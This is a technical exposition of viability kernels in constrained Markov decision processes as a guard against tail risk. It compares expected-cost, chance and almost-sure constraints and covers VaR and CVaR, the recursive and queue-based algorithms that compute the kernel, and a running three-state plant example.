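# Viability kernels in constrained Markov decision processes as a shield against tail risk

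## Decision processes, constraints and tail risk

A viability kernel is the set of states from which a decision-maker can keep a system out of failure forever, with probability one. Allowing only actions that keep the system inside the kernel removes catastrophic outcomes, whereas ordinary optimisation weighs them against reward. The difference matters most for tail risk, the risk of rare and very large losses, because the average outcome can be good even when the worst is ruinous.

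### The decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models decisions made in steps. At each step a decision-maker observes the state of a system and picks an action, and chance then determines the next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a finite MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ under action a, the transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), and a distribution p₀ over starting states. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A modeller can still account for relevant history, such as a machine's wear or the money already spent, by including it in the state, but this makes the set of states larger.

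A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind takes the whole history and returns a probability for each action. A stationary policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises. These simpler classes have practical advantages, because a history-dependent policy can be hard to store and a randomised one can be hard to defend in fields such as medicine, where a random number generator would choose part of a patient's treatment.

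The usual objective is the expected value of the discounted return,

r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For this objective the simplest policies are good enough. Grand-Clément proves that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state at once, and that its value v(s), the expected return from state s, is the only solution of the Bellman equation

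v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

The best action balances the immediate reward against the value of wherever it may lead. Some constraints destroy this tidy result.

Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, interpret discounting as a chance that the process ends. If the process stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever its state, the expected undiscounted sum of rewards until it stops equals the expected discounted sum without stopping. With γ = 0.99, such a process lasts 100 steps on average. Long-lived machinery calls for a γ much closer to 1; a process with hourly steps and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years needs a γ of about 0.999998. The choice of γ also determines how much a distant catastrophe counts. At γ = 0.99, a loss 69 steps away counts for half its size, and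 one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent, whereas a flat prohibition applies equally however far away the loss is.

The failure set F contains the states that the decision-maker must never enter, and its complement is the constraint set. The reward function does not determine F, so someone has to specify it separately.

### The three-state example

The running example is a small MDP in which an operator can run a plant at normal load or above it. Running above normal load earns a higher reward, but each such step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overheating the plant. The only action then available is an emergency cool-down, which works nine times in ten.

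| State | Action | Reward | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | hold | 1 | Home (1) |
| Home | reach | 3 | Home (0.999), Exposed (0.001) |
| Exposed | retreat | 0 | Home (0.9), Failed (0.1) |
| Failed | none | 0 | Failed (1) |

Failed is absorbing, which means that the system never leaves it. The transition into it carries a one-time penalty of L, so r(Exposed, retreat, Failed) = −L and a single retreat has an expected immediate reward of −0.1L. The discount factor is 0.99, the process starts at Home, and the failure set contains only Failed. L is left as a free parameter because much of the argument depends on its size.

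Home is the only state that offers a choice, so a stationary policy is determined by its probability of choosing "reach" there. Each "reach" leads to failure before the next return to Home with probability 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

### Three ways to constrain a policy

Researchers have formalized the requirement that a policy be safe as well as rewarding in many ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common forms in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. Most are variations on the three below, where c(s, a) is the cost of each step, d is a budget, H is a number of steps and ε is a small probability.

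| Constraint | Condition on the policy | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d | Very costly runs, if enough others are cheap |
| Chance | P( sₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ H ) ≤ ε | Failure in a share ε of runs |
| Almost sure | P( sₜ ∈ F for some t ) = 0 | No failure, except on a set of runs with probability zero |

The standard constraint is on expected cost. In a constrained MDP, in the form associated with Eitan Altman's work, the goal is to maximize expected return among policies whose expected total cost stays within the budget. This formulation is popular largely because it is convenient. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) note in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if any policy meets the budget, some stationary policy is optimal, and that linear programming can find it when the model is known.

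A change of variables explains why. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Expected return is a linear function of these numbers, and so is expected cost. The values of μ that some policy can produce are, as Grand-Clément shows, exactly the non-negative solutions of a set of linear flow equations, one for each state s′:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s, a, s′) μ(s, a).

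Time spent in a state equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. The budget adds one more linear inequality, and the problem becomes a linear programme. The corners of the original region correspond to deterministic policies, but the budget can create new corners between them, so the best constrained policy may have to randomise. In the three-state example, it might choose randomly between "reach" and "hold" on each visit to Home. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) cites earlier proofs that even a single constraint makes the problem NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic, which means that nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for it.

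An expected-cost constraint limits the average cost over runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that it does not guarantee that every realised trajectory stays within the budget. The paper's "high-probability" safety theorem shows that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy the algorithm selects meets the constraint on average. Individual trajectories under those policies can still exceed the budget.

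A chance constraint limits the share of runs that fail at all. It is harder to handle, because failure at any one of H steps counts and the events overlap. A common way round is Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applied to visits to the failure set, it gives

P( sₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ H ) ≤ E[ number of steps t ≤ H with sₜ ∈ F ].

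A policy that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below ε therefore satisfies the chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of this approach, assigning a cost of 1 − ε/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −ε/(T + 1) to each safe step from 0 to T. The subtracted terms sum to ε over the run, so an expected total cost of at most zero means at most ε unsafe steps on average. With discounting, the bound on the failure probability can loosen by an amount of order εT(1 − γ) unless the designer tightens the budget to compensate.

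A policy that satisfies the expected-cost constraint also satisfies the chance constraint, but a policy that satisfies the chance constraint can violate the expected-cost one, because a run with fifty unsafe steps counts fifty times in the expectation and only once in the probability. The gap is as wide as possible in the three-state example, since a run that enters Failed stays there for every remaining step. If the cost is instead 1 on entry to Failed and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected cost equals the probability of failure and the gap disappears. Whether the two constraints differ therefore depends on how the modeller defines the cost, which is easy to overlook when comparing methods by name.

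The almost-sure constraint sets ε to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a more general version, in which each step may cause one unit of damage and total damage must stay within a budget with probability one. Stationary policies are no longer enough. In the paper's counterexample, one action earns a reward and causes a unit of damage, while the other ends the episode. With a budget of five, the best plan is to take the first action five times and then stop, but a policy that depends only on the current state cannot track how many times it has taken the first action. The only stationary policy that stays within the budget stops at once and earns the least. Stationary policies suffice once the remaining budget is added to the state.

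McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require that the running total cost almost surely never exceed the budget. If costs are never negative, this is equivalent to requiring that the final total almost surely stay within budget, since the total can only rise. It is stricter when a later step can refund an earlier cost, as refuelling does for a vehicle that must not run dry on the way.

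Keeping a running total of cost makes computation hard. McMahan reports that finding an exact solution is NP-hard for every constraint type except expected cost, even when policies may randomise. McMahan also offers an efficient algorithm that loses no reward but may exceed the budget by a small margin. A budget of zero is easier to handle because there is no total to track, and whether an action is acceptable depends only on the current state.

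Viability belongs to this zero-budget case. Reinhardt and colleagues obtain it by attaching an infinite penalty to every forbidden state-action pair. A policy with finite expected cost then exists only on the largest set in which some policy can keep the system, whatever the random outcomes. This set is essentially the viability kernel. Any nonzero probability of incurring the penalty makes the expected cost infinite, so one chance in ten has the same effect as one in a billion. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually give more safety but less reward than constraints on averages, and that the choice should depend on how much safety the problem requires.

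### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Between an average and an absolute prohibition lie measures that summarise the bad end of a distribution in one number. Two come from finance. Let X be the total loss in a run and β a confidence level such as 0.95. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, define value-at-risk (VaR) as the smallest loss level that X stays at or below with probability at least β, and give an equivalent optimisation formula for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR):

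VaR_β(X) = min { z : P(X ≤ z) ≥ β }

CVaR_β(X) = min over z of { z + E[ max(X − z, 0) ] / (1 − β) }

CVaR is the average loss over the worst 1 − β share of outcomes. For a continuous distribution it equals the average of all losses at or above VaR. A discrete distribution needs more care, as a small example from Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, makes plain. A loss is 0 with probability 0.80, 10 with probability 0.15 and 50 with probability 0.05. At β = 0.90:

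VaR = 10, because P(X ≤ 0) = 0.80 and P(X ≤ 10) = 0.95.

CVaR = (0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.10 = 30.

The worst tenth of outcomes consists of the whole 5 per cent at 50 and a third of the 15 per cent at 10, so its average loss is 30. Averaging every loss of 10 or more would give only 20, because those losses make up a fifth of the outcomes. Shorthand formulas can also overstate CVaR. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026) first defines it as the sum of all probability-weighted losses at or above VaR, divided by 1 − β, which here comes to 40; the linear programme that follows correctly gives 30. The distinction matters for catastrophes because a model with a single disastrous outcome has a highly discrete loss distribution.

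If the largest loss rises from 50 to 5,000, VaR stays at 10, while CVaR climbs to 2,505. Sarykalin and colleagues treat VaR's insensitivity to the size of extreme losses as a defect or a virtue, depending on the circumstances. A VaR limit allows positions with a tiny chance of an enormous loss, such as "naked" options, which the seller has not hedged. But CVaR depends on an accurate estimate of the tail, so VaR is more stable where data on extreme losses are poor.

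CVaR can also be computed as a worst case over probabilities. It is the highest expected loss that an adversary can cause by reassigning probabilities without multiplying any outcome's probability by more than 1/(1 − β). At β = 0.90 the limit is a factor of ten. In Oliveira's example, the adversary raises the probability of the loss of 50 from 0.05 to 0.5 and assigns the other 0.5 to the loss of 10, which again gives a CVaR of 30. When β is zero, no reweighting is possible, so CVaR equals the mean loss. As β approaches one, CVaR approaches the largest loss that has nonzero probability.

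Requiring VaR_β(X) ≤ z is the same as requiring P(X > z) ≤ 1 − β, so a cap on VaR is a chance constraint on the size of the loss. The same cap on CVaR at the same level β is at least as strict, since CVaR is never below VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev made that point in the abstract of *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, which introduced CVaR.

Both measures also appear in the literature under other names and with the sign reversed. CVaR is also called average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk, expected shortfall or superquantile. Grand-Clément and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) apply it to returns, where the lowest outcomes are the bad ones, so their CVaR averages the bottom of the distribution. Here X is always a loss, so the bad outcomes are in the upper tail.

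In an MDP, both measures cause the same problem as damage budgets. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) attributes this to such risk measures being neither additive over steps nor Markovian, so the step-by-step logic of the Bellman equation fails. Whether a further loss pushes a run into the worst 5 per cent depends on what the run has already lost, which the current state may not record. One remedy is to apply the risk measure again at every step, to the immediate outcome plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. Grand-Clément shows that this nested version restores dynamic programming, but it measures something different from CVaR over the whole run. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) warns against confusing the two, which the word "conditional" makes easy to do. Below, CVaR means the static version, which is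 applied once to the total.

In the three-state example, if only the loss from failure counts, a single "reach" from Home, followed by "retreat" if the plant overheats, gives X = L with probability 0.0001 and X = 0 otherwise. At β = 0.99, VaR is zero however large L is, and CVaR is 0.0001 × L / 0.01, or L/100. At β = 0.9999, VaR is still zero and CVaR is L.

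## The viability kernel and how it is computed

A policy can meet a zero-budget constraint only if the system starts in the viability kernel. For a small model, a short algorithm computes the kernel exactly.

### From Nagumo to Aubin

The idea of a viability kernel comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin developed to study systems that must stay within limits to survive. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) contrasted it with optimal control, which assigns a cost to each trajectory and selects the one with the lowest cost. Optimal control assumes that there is a decision-maker, that enough is known about the future to calculate the costs, and that decisions are made once and for all at the start. Aubin thought these assumptions fit economics and the social sciences poorly, and proposed the weaker requirement that trajectories obey the constraints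 at every instant.

In *Viability Theory*, Aubin (1991) credits the first theorem to Nagumo, who proved it in 1942, before the theory existed. Take a differential equation x′ = f(x) with f continuous, and a closed and bounded set K. Every point of K is the start of a solution that stays in K forever if and only if the velocity f(x) never points out of K at its boundary. We can therefore tell whether such solutions exist by checking f only at the boundary. For the interval from 0 to 1, the condition is f(0) ≥ 0 and f(1) ≤ 0.

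Aubin's chapter *Viability Theorems* extends the result to differential inclusions, in which each state permits a set of velocities. A controlled system is a differential inclusion because each control gives a different velocity. A set is a viability domain if, at every boundary point, at least one permitted velocity does not point outward. Most constraint sets are not viability domains, but Aubin shows that every closed set contains a largest closed viability domain, called its viability kernel, which may be empty.

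A car approaching a wall is a simple example. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed and b the strongest deceleration its brakes can produce. The constraint is d ≥ 0, and the kernel is the set of states in which d is at least the stopping distance, v²/2b. At 20 metres per second, with b equal to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the wall, it still satisfies the constraint but can no longer avoid a collision. The driver can briefly do anything inside the kernel but must brake fully on its boundary. Aubin's 1982 paper describes the same pattern for systems in general. A system can keep its present control while it is away from the boundary, but when it reaches the boundary moving outward, it must find another control or enlarge the set of permitted states.

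### The definition for an MDP

In an MDP time moves in steps and chance has a say in the next state, so the definition asks for a policy that works with probability one:

The viability kernel K is the set of states from which some policy π keeps the process out of the failure set F at every time step with probability 1:

K = { s : for some policy π, P( sₜ ∉ F for all t ≥ 0 | s₀ = s, π ) = 1 }.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) instead requires P(sₜ ∉ F) = 1 for each t separately. The two conditions are equivalent, because countably many events that each have probability one all occur together with probability one. The paper's convention is to start counting at t = 1, so its kernel may include a failure state from which the system can recover. Here the starting state counts too, so the kernel contains no failure states.

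Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put a state in the kernel if the infimum of its failure probability over all policies is zero. An infimum need not be attained by any policy. For example, if an operator could pick any positive whole number n and then fail with probability 1/n, the infimum would be zero even though every choice carried some risk. This cannot happen with finitely many states and actions, because every state outside the kernel has a failure probability bounded away from zero, as shown below. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) proves a similar result for games in which a team must avoid certain states against an opponent. If the team can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one, it can succeed with probability one.

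### Neighbouring sets

Several other sets have similar names or similar definitions. They can differ widely even in the three-state example.

| Set | What it contains | In the three-state example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint set | States outside the failure set | Home, Exposed |
| Viability kernel | States from which some policy avoids failure forever, almost surely | Home |
| Invariance kernel | States from which every policy does so | None |
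| Worst-case kernel | States from which some policy avoids failure against an adversary | Home |

The constraint set describes the present only. Exposed belongs to it because the plant has not failed yet.

Aubin defines the invariance kernel as the largest closed subset of the constraint set that no solution starting in it ever leaves, so it suits a system with no controller or an untrusted one. In the example it is empty, because an operator at Home may choose "reach". Despite the similar name, a *controlled* invariant set needs only at least one action in each state that keeps the next state inside the set with probability one. The viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant subset of the constraint set, and it is usually much bigger than the invariance kernel.

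Arvelo and Martins (2012), in *Control Design for Markov Chains under Safety Constraints*, compute another set, which excludes states that the system cannot keep revisiting. Their example has eight states and two actions, and state 4 is forbidden. The set excludes state 6 because both actions there have a positive chance of leading to state 4. It excludes state 5 because no policy returns to it again and again, even though the system can avoid moving from it into state 4. This restriction suits a patrol robot, which has to keep visiting places. The viability kernel only requires that the system can avoid failure, so it also includes viable states that the system passes through only once.

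### Chance or an adversary

Control engineers often define the kernel by the worst case. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, it contains the states from which some policy keeps the system out of the failure set regardless of an adversarial disturbance. In a finite MDP, this kernel is the same as the one for safety with probability one if the adversary can pick exactly the outcomes that have positive probability.

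*Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that also covers a more general case. If the adversary can force a failure from state s, it can do so within some fixed number of steps. Over those steps, chance has a positive probability of picking the outcomes the adversary would have picked, so no policy starting from s is safe with probability one. Conversely, a policy that survives every possible choice of outcomes also survives random ones.

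*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2010) gives a condition under which the kernel for a confidence level of 100 per cent is the worst-case kernel. There must be countably many scenarios, each with positive probability, where a scenario is a complete sequence of disturbances up to a finite horizon. The state space does not have to be finite. Over an infinite horizon the condition breaks down, since any particular endless sequence of coin tosses has probability zero. The two kernels are still the same in a finite MDP, because a failure always happens at some finite step, and the disturbances up to that step have positive probability.

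With continuous disturbances, the two kernels can differ. If a disturbance is uniform between 0 and 1 and causes failure only at exactly 0.5, failure has probability zero, but an adversary who chooses the disturbance can still cause it. Gaussian noise raises a more practical problem. When it acts on a state that must stay within bounds, every state has some chance of leaving those bounds at the next step, so both kernels are empty. An engineer can make the worst-case kernel non-empty by assuming a limit on the size of disturbances, but the kernel then protects only against disturbances within that limit.

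Treating chance as an adversary gives the same answer when the task is to avoid something, but not always when the task is to reach a goal. Someone who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads will almost surely succeed, but an adversary could choose tails every time. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) notes that exact probabilities do not affect whether a goal is reached almost surely, but treating chance as an adversary can change the answer.

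### The recursion

Computing the kernel from its definition would mean searching through all policies over an infinite future. A recursion avoids this by looking one step ahead, repeatedly. For any set of states K, let P(K | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s into K, and let

Pre(K) = { s : for some action a, P(K | s, a) = 1 }.

Start with K₀, the constraint set. Wang and Zhang then use the recursion

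Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ).

K₁ contains the permitted states from which some action certainly leads to a permitted state. K₂ contains the permitted states from which some action certainly leads into K₁, so the process can stay safe for at least two steps. By induction, Kₖ is the set of states from which some policy almost surely stays out of F for the next k steps. Each round can delete states but never restores any, so each set is contained in the previous one.

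In a finite MDP the deletions must stop, leaving a final set K*. Every state in K* has an action that keeps the system in K* with probability one. A policy that always takes such an action almost surely stays in K* forever, so every state in K* is viable. Conversely, if a policy can avoid failure forever from some state, it can do so for any finite number of steps, so no round deletes that state. K* is therefore exactly the viability kernel. The safe policy depends only on the current state and never randomises.

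A similar argument shows that the kernel is the largest controlled invariant subset of the constraint set. Let C be any such subset, which lies in K₀ by definition. If C lies in Kₖ, each of its states has an action that certainly leads back into C, and therefore into Kₖ, so C also lies in Kₖ₊₁. No round removes any state of C, so C lies in the kernel. A designer can use this to prove that a state is viable without computing the whole kernel, by finding a controlled invariant set that contains the state and avoids F.

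Stopping the recursion early is risky because each Kₖ contains the kernel but may also contain states from which the operator can keep the system within its constraints for k steps and no longer.

### What infinite state spaces require

With infinitely many states, the deletions may never end. Without further conditions, the intersection of all the sets Kₖ can then include states outside the viability kernel, because a state that allows survival for every finite number of steps may not allow survival forever.

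Suppose an operator sets a dial to a number between 0 and 1. The number then doubles at every step, and the system fails once it exceeds 1. A smaller positive setting delays failure, but only 0 prevents it. After k rounds, the recursion has kept the starting position and the numbers from 0 to 2⁻ᵏ. The intersection of these sets over all k contains only the starting position and 0, which is the correct kernel.

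Without the safe choice, every policy eventually fails. This happens if the dial has no zero setting, if zero triggers an immediate failure, or if the constraint set excludes 0. The starting position still remains after every round of the recursion, because for any finite horizon some tiny setting avoids failure for that long.

Theorem 1 of Wang and Zhang has one condition against each of these three faults:

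- The action set is non-empty and compact, which for sets of numbers or vectors means closed and bounded. A dial without a zero setting violates this.
- The transition probabilities are weakly continuous: a small change in state or action makes only a small change in the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state. A dial that works at every setting except zero violates this.
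- The constraint set K₀ is closed. A constraint set that excludes only the limiting value 0 violates this.

Under these conditions the sets Kₖ converge to the kernel K, the largest controlled invariant subset of K₀, which satisfies K = K₀ ∩ Pre(K).

The main step in the proof is finding one action that works for all horizons at once. Weak continuity implies that the probability of landing in a closed set can jump up at a limit but never down, so if every action in a convergent sequence leads into the set with probability one, the limiting action does too. Together with compactness, this makes Pre(K) closed whenever K is closed, so every Kₖ is closed. For a state in all of them, the actions that lead into Kₖ with probability one form a non-empty compact set for each k, and these sets are nested. Nested non-empty compact sets have a point in common, so some action a* belongs to all of them.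 It leads into every Kₖ with probability one, and hence into their intersection. Wang and Zhang then use a measurable selection theorem to combine these choices into a single stationary policy.

### An algorithm for finite MDPs

Implementing the recursion by working backwards from the failure set is faster than rescanning the whole MDP in every round. In the pseudocode below, succ(s, a) is the set of states that action a can reach from s with positive probability.

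```
for each state s outside F:
    viable(s) := all actions available in s
removed := F
queue   := F

while queue is not empty:
    take a state t out of queue
    for each pair (s, a) with t in succ(s, a):
        if s is not in removed and a is in viable(s):
            delete a from viable(s)
            if viable(s) is empty:
                add s to removed and to queue

return all states not in removed, with their sets viable(s)
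```

When the algorithm removes a state, it also deletes every action that might lead there. If a state has no actions left, the algorithm removes it too. The remaining states form the kernel, and their remaining actions are the viable ones, those whose every possible successor lies in the kernel. A controller can then block all other actions.

The algorithm examines each possible transition at most once, so its running time grows linearly with the number m of transitions. Chatterjee and colleagues give this O(m) bound and call the removed states a random attractor, the region from which random transitions can take the system into the failure set. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) states the bound as O(|Q|²|A|) for |Q| states and |A| actions. In a dense model the two bounds are the same, because each of the |Q||A| state-action pairs can have up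 to |Q| successors.

If the system must avoid several failure sets, the modeller can merge them into one. It can be much harder to check the looser requirement that each run avoid at least one of the sets, which may differ from run to run. Chatterjee and colleagues report that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general algorithm is very unlikely.

In the three-state example the queue starts with Failed. The only action elsewhere that can lead there is "retreat", from Exposed. The algorithm deletes it, and since Exposed has no other action, Exposed drops out. It then looks for actions that can lead to Exposed and finds "reach". Home loses "reach" but keeps "hold", which leads only to Home, and the algorithm stops. In terms of the recursion:

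K₀ = {Home, Exposed}

K₁ = {Home}

K₂ = {Home}

The kernel is Home alone, and "hold" is the only viable action.

A safety check that looked only at the next state would have allowed "reach", because from Home that action leads to Home or to Exposed, and neither is a failure state. But once in Exposed, the operator has no safe action left. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) describes the same problem in running robots. A step can avoid an immediate fall but leave the robot in a state where a later fall is unavoidable. The paper's algorithm alternately trims a list of state-action pairs and a list of states until neither changes.

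How much the recursion adds depends on the system. In the spring-legged models that Heim and Spröwitz studied, the viable state-action pairs were nearly always the same as the pairs that avoid failure at the next step. Checking one step ahead would have been almost enough, because one step of their model covers a complete stride. With a time step of a hundredth of a second, the same check would miss many more nonviable pairs.

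### Grids and their cost

Few physical systems have finitely many states. The classic method for continuous systems is Patrick Saint-Pierre's viability kernel algorithm, which replaces space and time with a grid and computes the kernel on the grid. Coquelin, Martin and Munos (2007), in *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Viability Problems*, explain that the computed kernel converges to the true one as the grid spacing shrinks to zero.

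The computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per axis, a two-dimensional grid has 10,000 points, a four-dimensional one 100 million and a six-dimensional one a trillion. Coquelin and colleagues wrote in 2007 that grid algorithms did not work above three dimensions. In 2018, Heim and Spröwitz still called the general case intractable, although faster methods for particular classes of system could generally handle six to ten dimensions.

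Coquelin and colleagues tried to get by with fewer points. Let τ(x) be the longest time for which any control can keep the system inside the constraint set from x, and define

V(x) = γ^τ(x), with 0 < γ < 1.

Inside the kernel, τ is infinite and V is zero, so the algorithm finds the kernel by finding where V is zero. V satisfies a Bellman equation, which lets the algorithm estimate it at scattered points and interpolate between them. One application used a four-dimensional model of a wastewater digester, in which bacteria break down organic matter and a build-up of fatty acids can kill them. The only control was the flow of liquid, which could be on or off. The computation used 200,000 points, equivalent to about 21 along each axis, and took under three minutes on a 1.8 GHz computer.

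An estimate of V is never exactly zero, so the method accepts every state whose value falls below a small threshold. A two-dimensional test used a threshold of 0.01 and a discount of 0.95 per step. Since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01, the method can accept a state from which the system must leave the constraint set after 90 steps. The paper proves that, with a suitable threshold, the approximate kernel contains the true one and extends only a little beyond it. This guarantee is good for mapping the system's behaviour but unsuitable for a safety mechanism, because the extra states are unsafe.

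Grid methods can have the same fault. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), existing algorithms guarantee their answer only in the limit of an infinitely fine grid. At any actual resolution, the computed kernel may leave out some safe states and include some unsafe ones. The paper's own method overestimates the set of states from which failure is unavoidable at every resolution, so the computed kernel is smaller than the true one. This error reduces performance rather than safety.

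Applying Nagumo's boundary condition can reduce the computation. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) represents a candidate safe set by a function h that is non-negative inside the set, and tests the grid cells on the set's boundary. The set passes if, in each of these cells, some control keeps h from falling. The authors prove that their algorithm, once it converges, recovers the kernel of the initial candidate set. The method saves the most computation when the initial set is already close to its kernel.

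### Possible and probable transitions

The algorithm for finite MDPs uses only the set of states each action can reach, not the probabilities of reaching them, so two MDPs with the same possible transitions have the same kernel. According to *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018), this kind of analysis may as well treat all possible outcomes as equally likely.

In the three-state example, the kernel would still contain only Home whether the chance of overheating were one in two or one in a trillion. If the chance were exactly zero, "reach" would become a viable action. If "retreat" always worked, the kernel would also include Exposed.

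This is useful for rare catastrophes, because their probabilities are hard to estimate and computing the kernel does not require them. A modeller who underestimates the chance of overheating by a factor of a hundred still gets the correct kernel. However, the kernel is extremely sensitive to whether a probability is small or zero. If the modeller leaves out a possible transition, the kernel may be too large, and if they include every conceivable accident, it may be empty. The modeller has to decide whether an event can happen rather than how likely it is, and for many real hazards that is no easier.

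### Outside the kernel

Much of the literature treats failure as inevitable from any state outside the kernel. Massiani and colleagues, like Heim and Spröwitz, write that any such state leads to failure in finite time, and Coquelin and colleagues call the system "doomed". The claim is correct for the deterministic dynamics that all three papers assume, because if no control can keep such a system safe forever, every control eventually leads to failure.

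The claim is false when transitions are random. From Exposed the plant returns to Home nine times in ten, and an operator who then chooses "hold" stays safe forever. But from any state outside the kernel, every policy has a positive probability of failure. In a finite MDP that probability also has a positive lower bound, so no choice of policy can make it arbitrarily small. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability, and suppose the recursion deletes a state in round k. Whatever action the operator takes there, at least one possible successor is a failure state or a state deleted in an earlier round. The system therefore moves at least one round closer to failure with probability at least p, and it fails within k steps with probability at least pᵏ. This bound is often very loose. For Exposed it gives 0.001, while the true figure is 0.1.

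Recovery also differs between the deterministic and stochastic cases. Aubin shows that in the deterministic case the boundary of the kernel is semi-permeable, meaning that a solution can leave the kernel but cannot cross into its interior from the rest of the constraint set. If it could, its starting point would already have been viable. With randomness, a system can cross into the kernel from outside, as the plant does whenever "retreat" succeeds.

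In a finite MDP, a system outside the kernel can survive indefinitely only through such a crossing. While it remains outside, it has at least a fixed positive probability of failing within some fixed number of steps, so it almost surely ends up either in the kernel or in the failure set. If the kernel is empty, the system eventually fails with probability 1 under every policy. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that a system without control has a positive probability of surviving forever from some state if and only if the permitted region contains a non-empty set that the system almost surely never leaves.

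A system can last a long time on average even when its viability kernel is empty. In an example from Doyen and De Lara, a number x must stay in {−1, 0, 1}. At each step the controller adds 1 or −1, and a random disturbance adds 1 or −1, with probability p each, or otherwise 0. At 0 the controller has to move, and the disturbance may push x the same way and out of the set, so the first round of the recursion deletes 0. From 1 or −1 the controller can move x back towards 0, but x may then land on 0, so the second round deletes those two states as well. The kernel is therefore empty for every p strictly between zero and one half. Under the best policy, a system that starts at 0 lasts 2/p steps on average, which is 200 steps when p is 1 per cent and two million when p is one in a million.

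## How the kernel restricts policies

Because the kernel is a set of states and a policy picks actions, a designer needs the matching set of state-action pairs to restrict the policy.

### Viable state-action pairs

A pair (s, a) is viable if s lies in the kernel K and every possible successor lies there too:

Q = { (s, a) : s ∈ K and P(K | s, a) = 1 }.

*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) calls Q the viable set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines Q separately for each kernel state, as the set of safe actions in that state. Every kernel state has at least one viable action, so the states that appear in Q make up K. In the three-state example, Q contains only the pair (Home, hold).

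Unlike K, Q specifies which actions are viable in each state. Heim and Spröwitz compared two models of a running leg, one with a linear spring and one with a jointed leg whose stiffness varies as it bends. Both models had the same kernel, but the jointed leg had many more viable pairs, so its controller could choose from a wider range of landing angles. A leg with exactly one viable angle in each kernel state could have an equally large kernel, but only one policy would be safe from every state in it, and any error in executing that policy would lead to a fall.

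A designer may want to restrict the policy further, but cannot use every subset of Q. If a subset leaves out the only viable action in some state, a policy that reaches that state has no allowed action. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe therefore define a control constraint as a set of state-action pairs in which each pair leads to a state that also has a pair in the set. The union of two control constraints is another control constraint, and Q is the largest.

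### Why viable actions are necessary and sufficient

In a finite MDP that starts in the kernel, a policy avoids failure forever with probability 1 if and only if it gives non-viable actions zero probability after every history that can occur.

One direction follows from the argument for the recursion. Viable actions lead from K only into K, so a policy that starts in K and takes only viable actions almost surely stays in K and never fails.

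For the converse, suppose that the policy sometimes takes a non-viable action, and consider the earliest step at which this can happen. All previous actions were viable, so the current state is in K. By definition, the non-viable action has a possible successor outside K, and every policy has a positive chance of failure from there. The chances of reaching this step, taking the action, landing outside K and then failing are all positive, so the policy has a positive chance of failure.

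The proof covers randomised and history-dependent policies. It also excludes policies that take even very small risks. If the operator at Home chooses "reach" with probability one in a million at each step, the chance of failure is about one in ten billion per step, and over an infinite horizon the plant almost surely fails.

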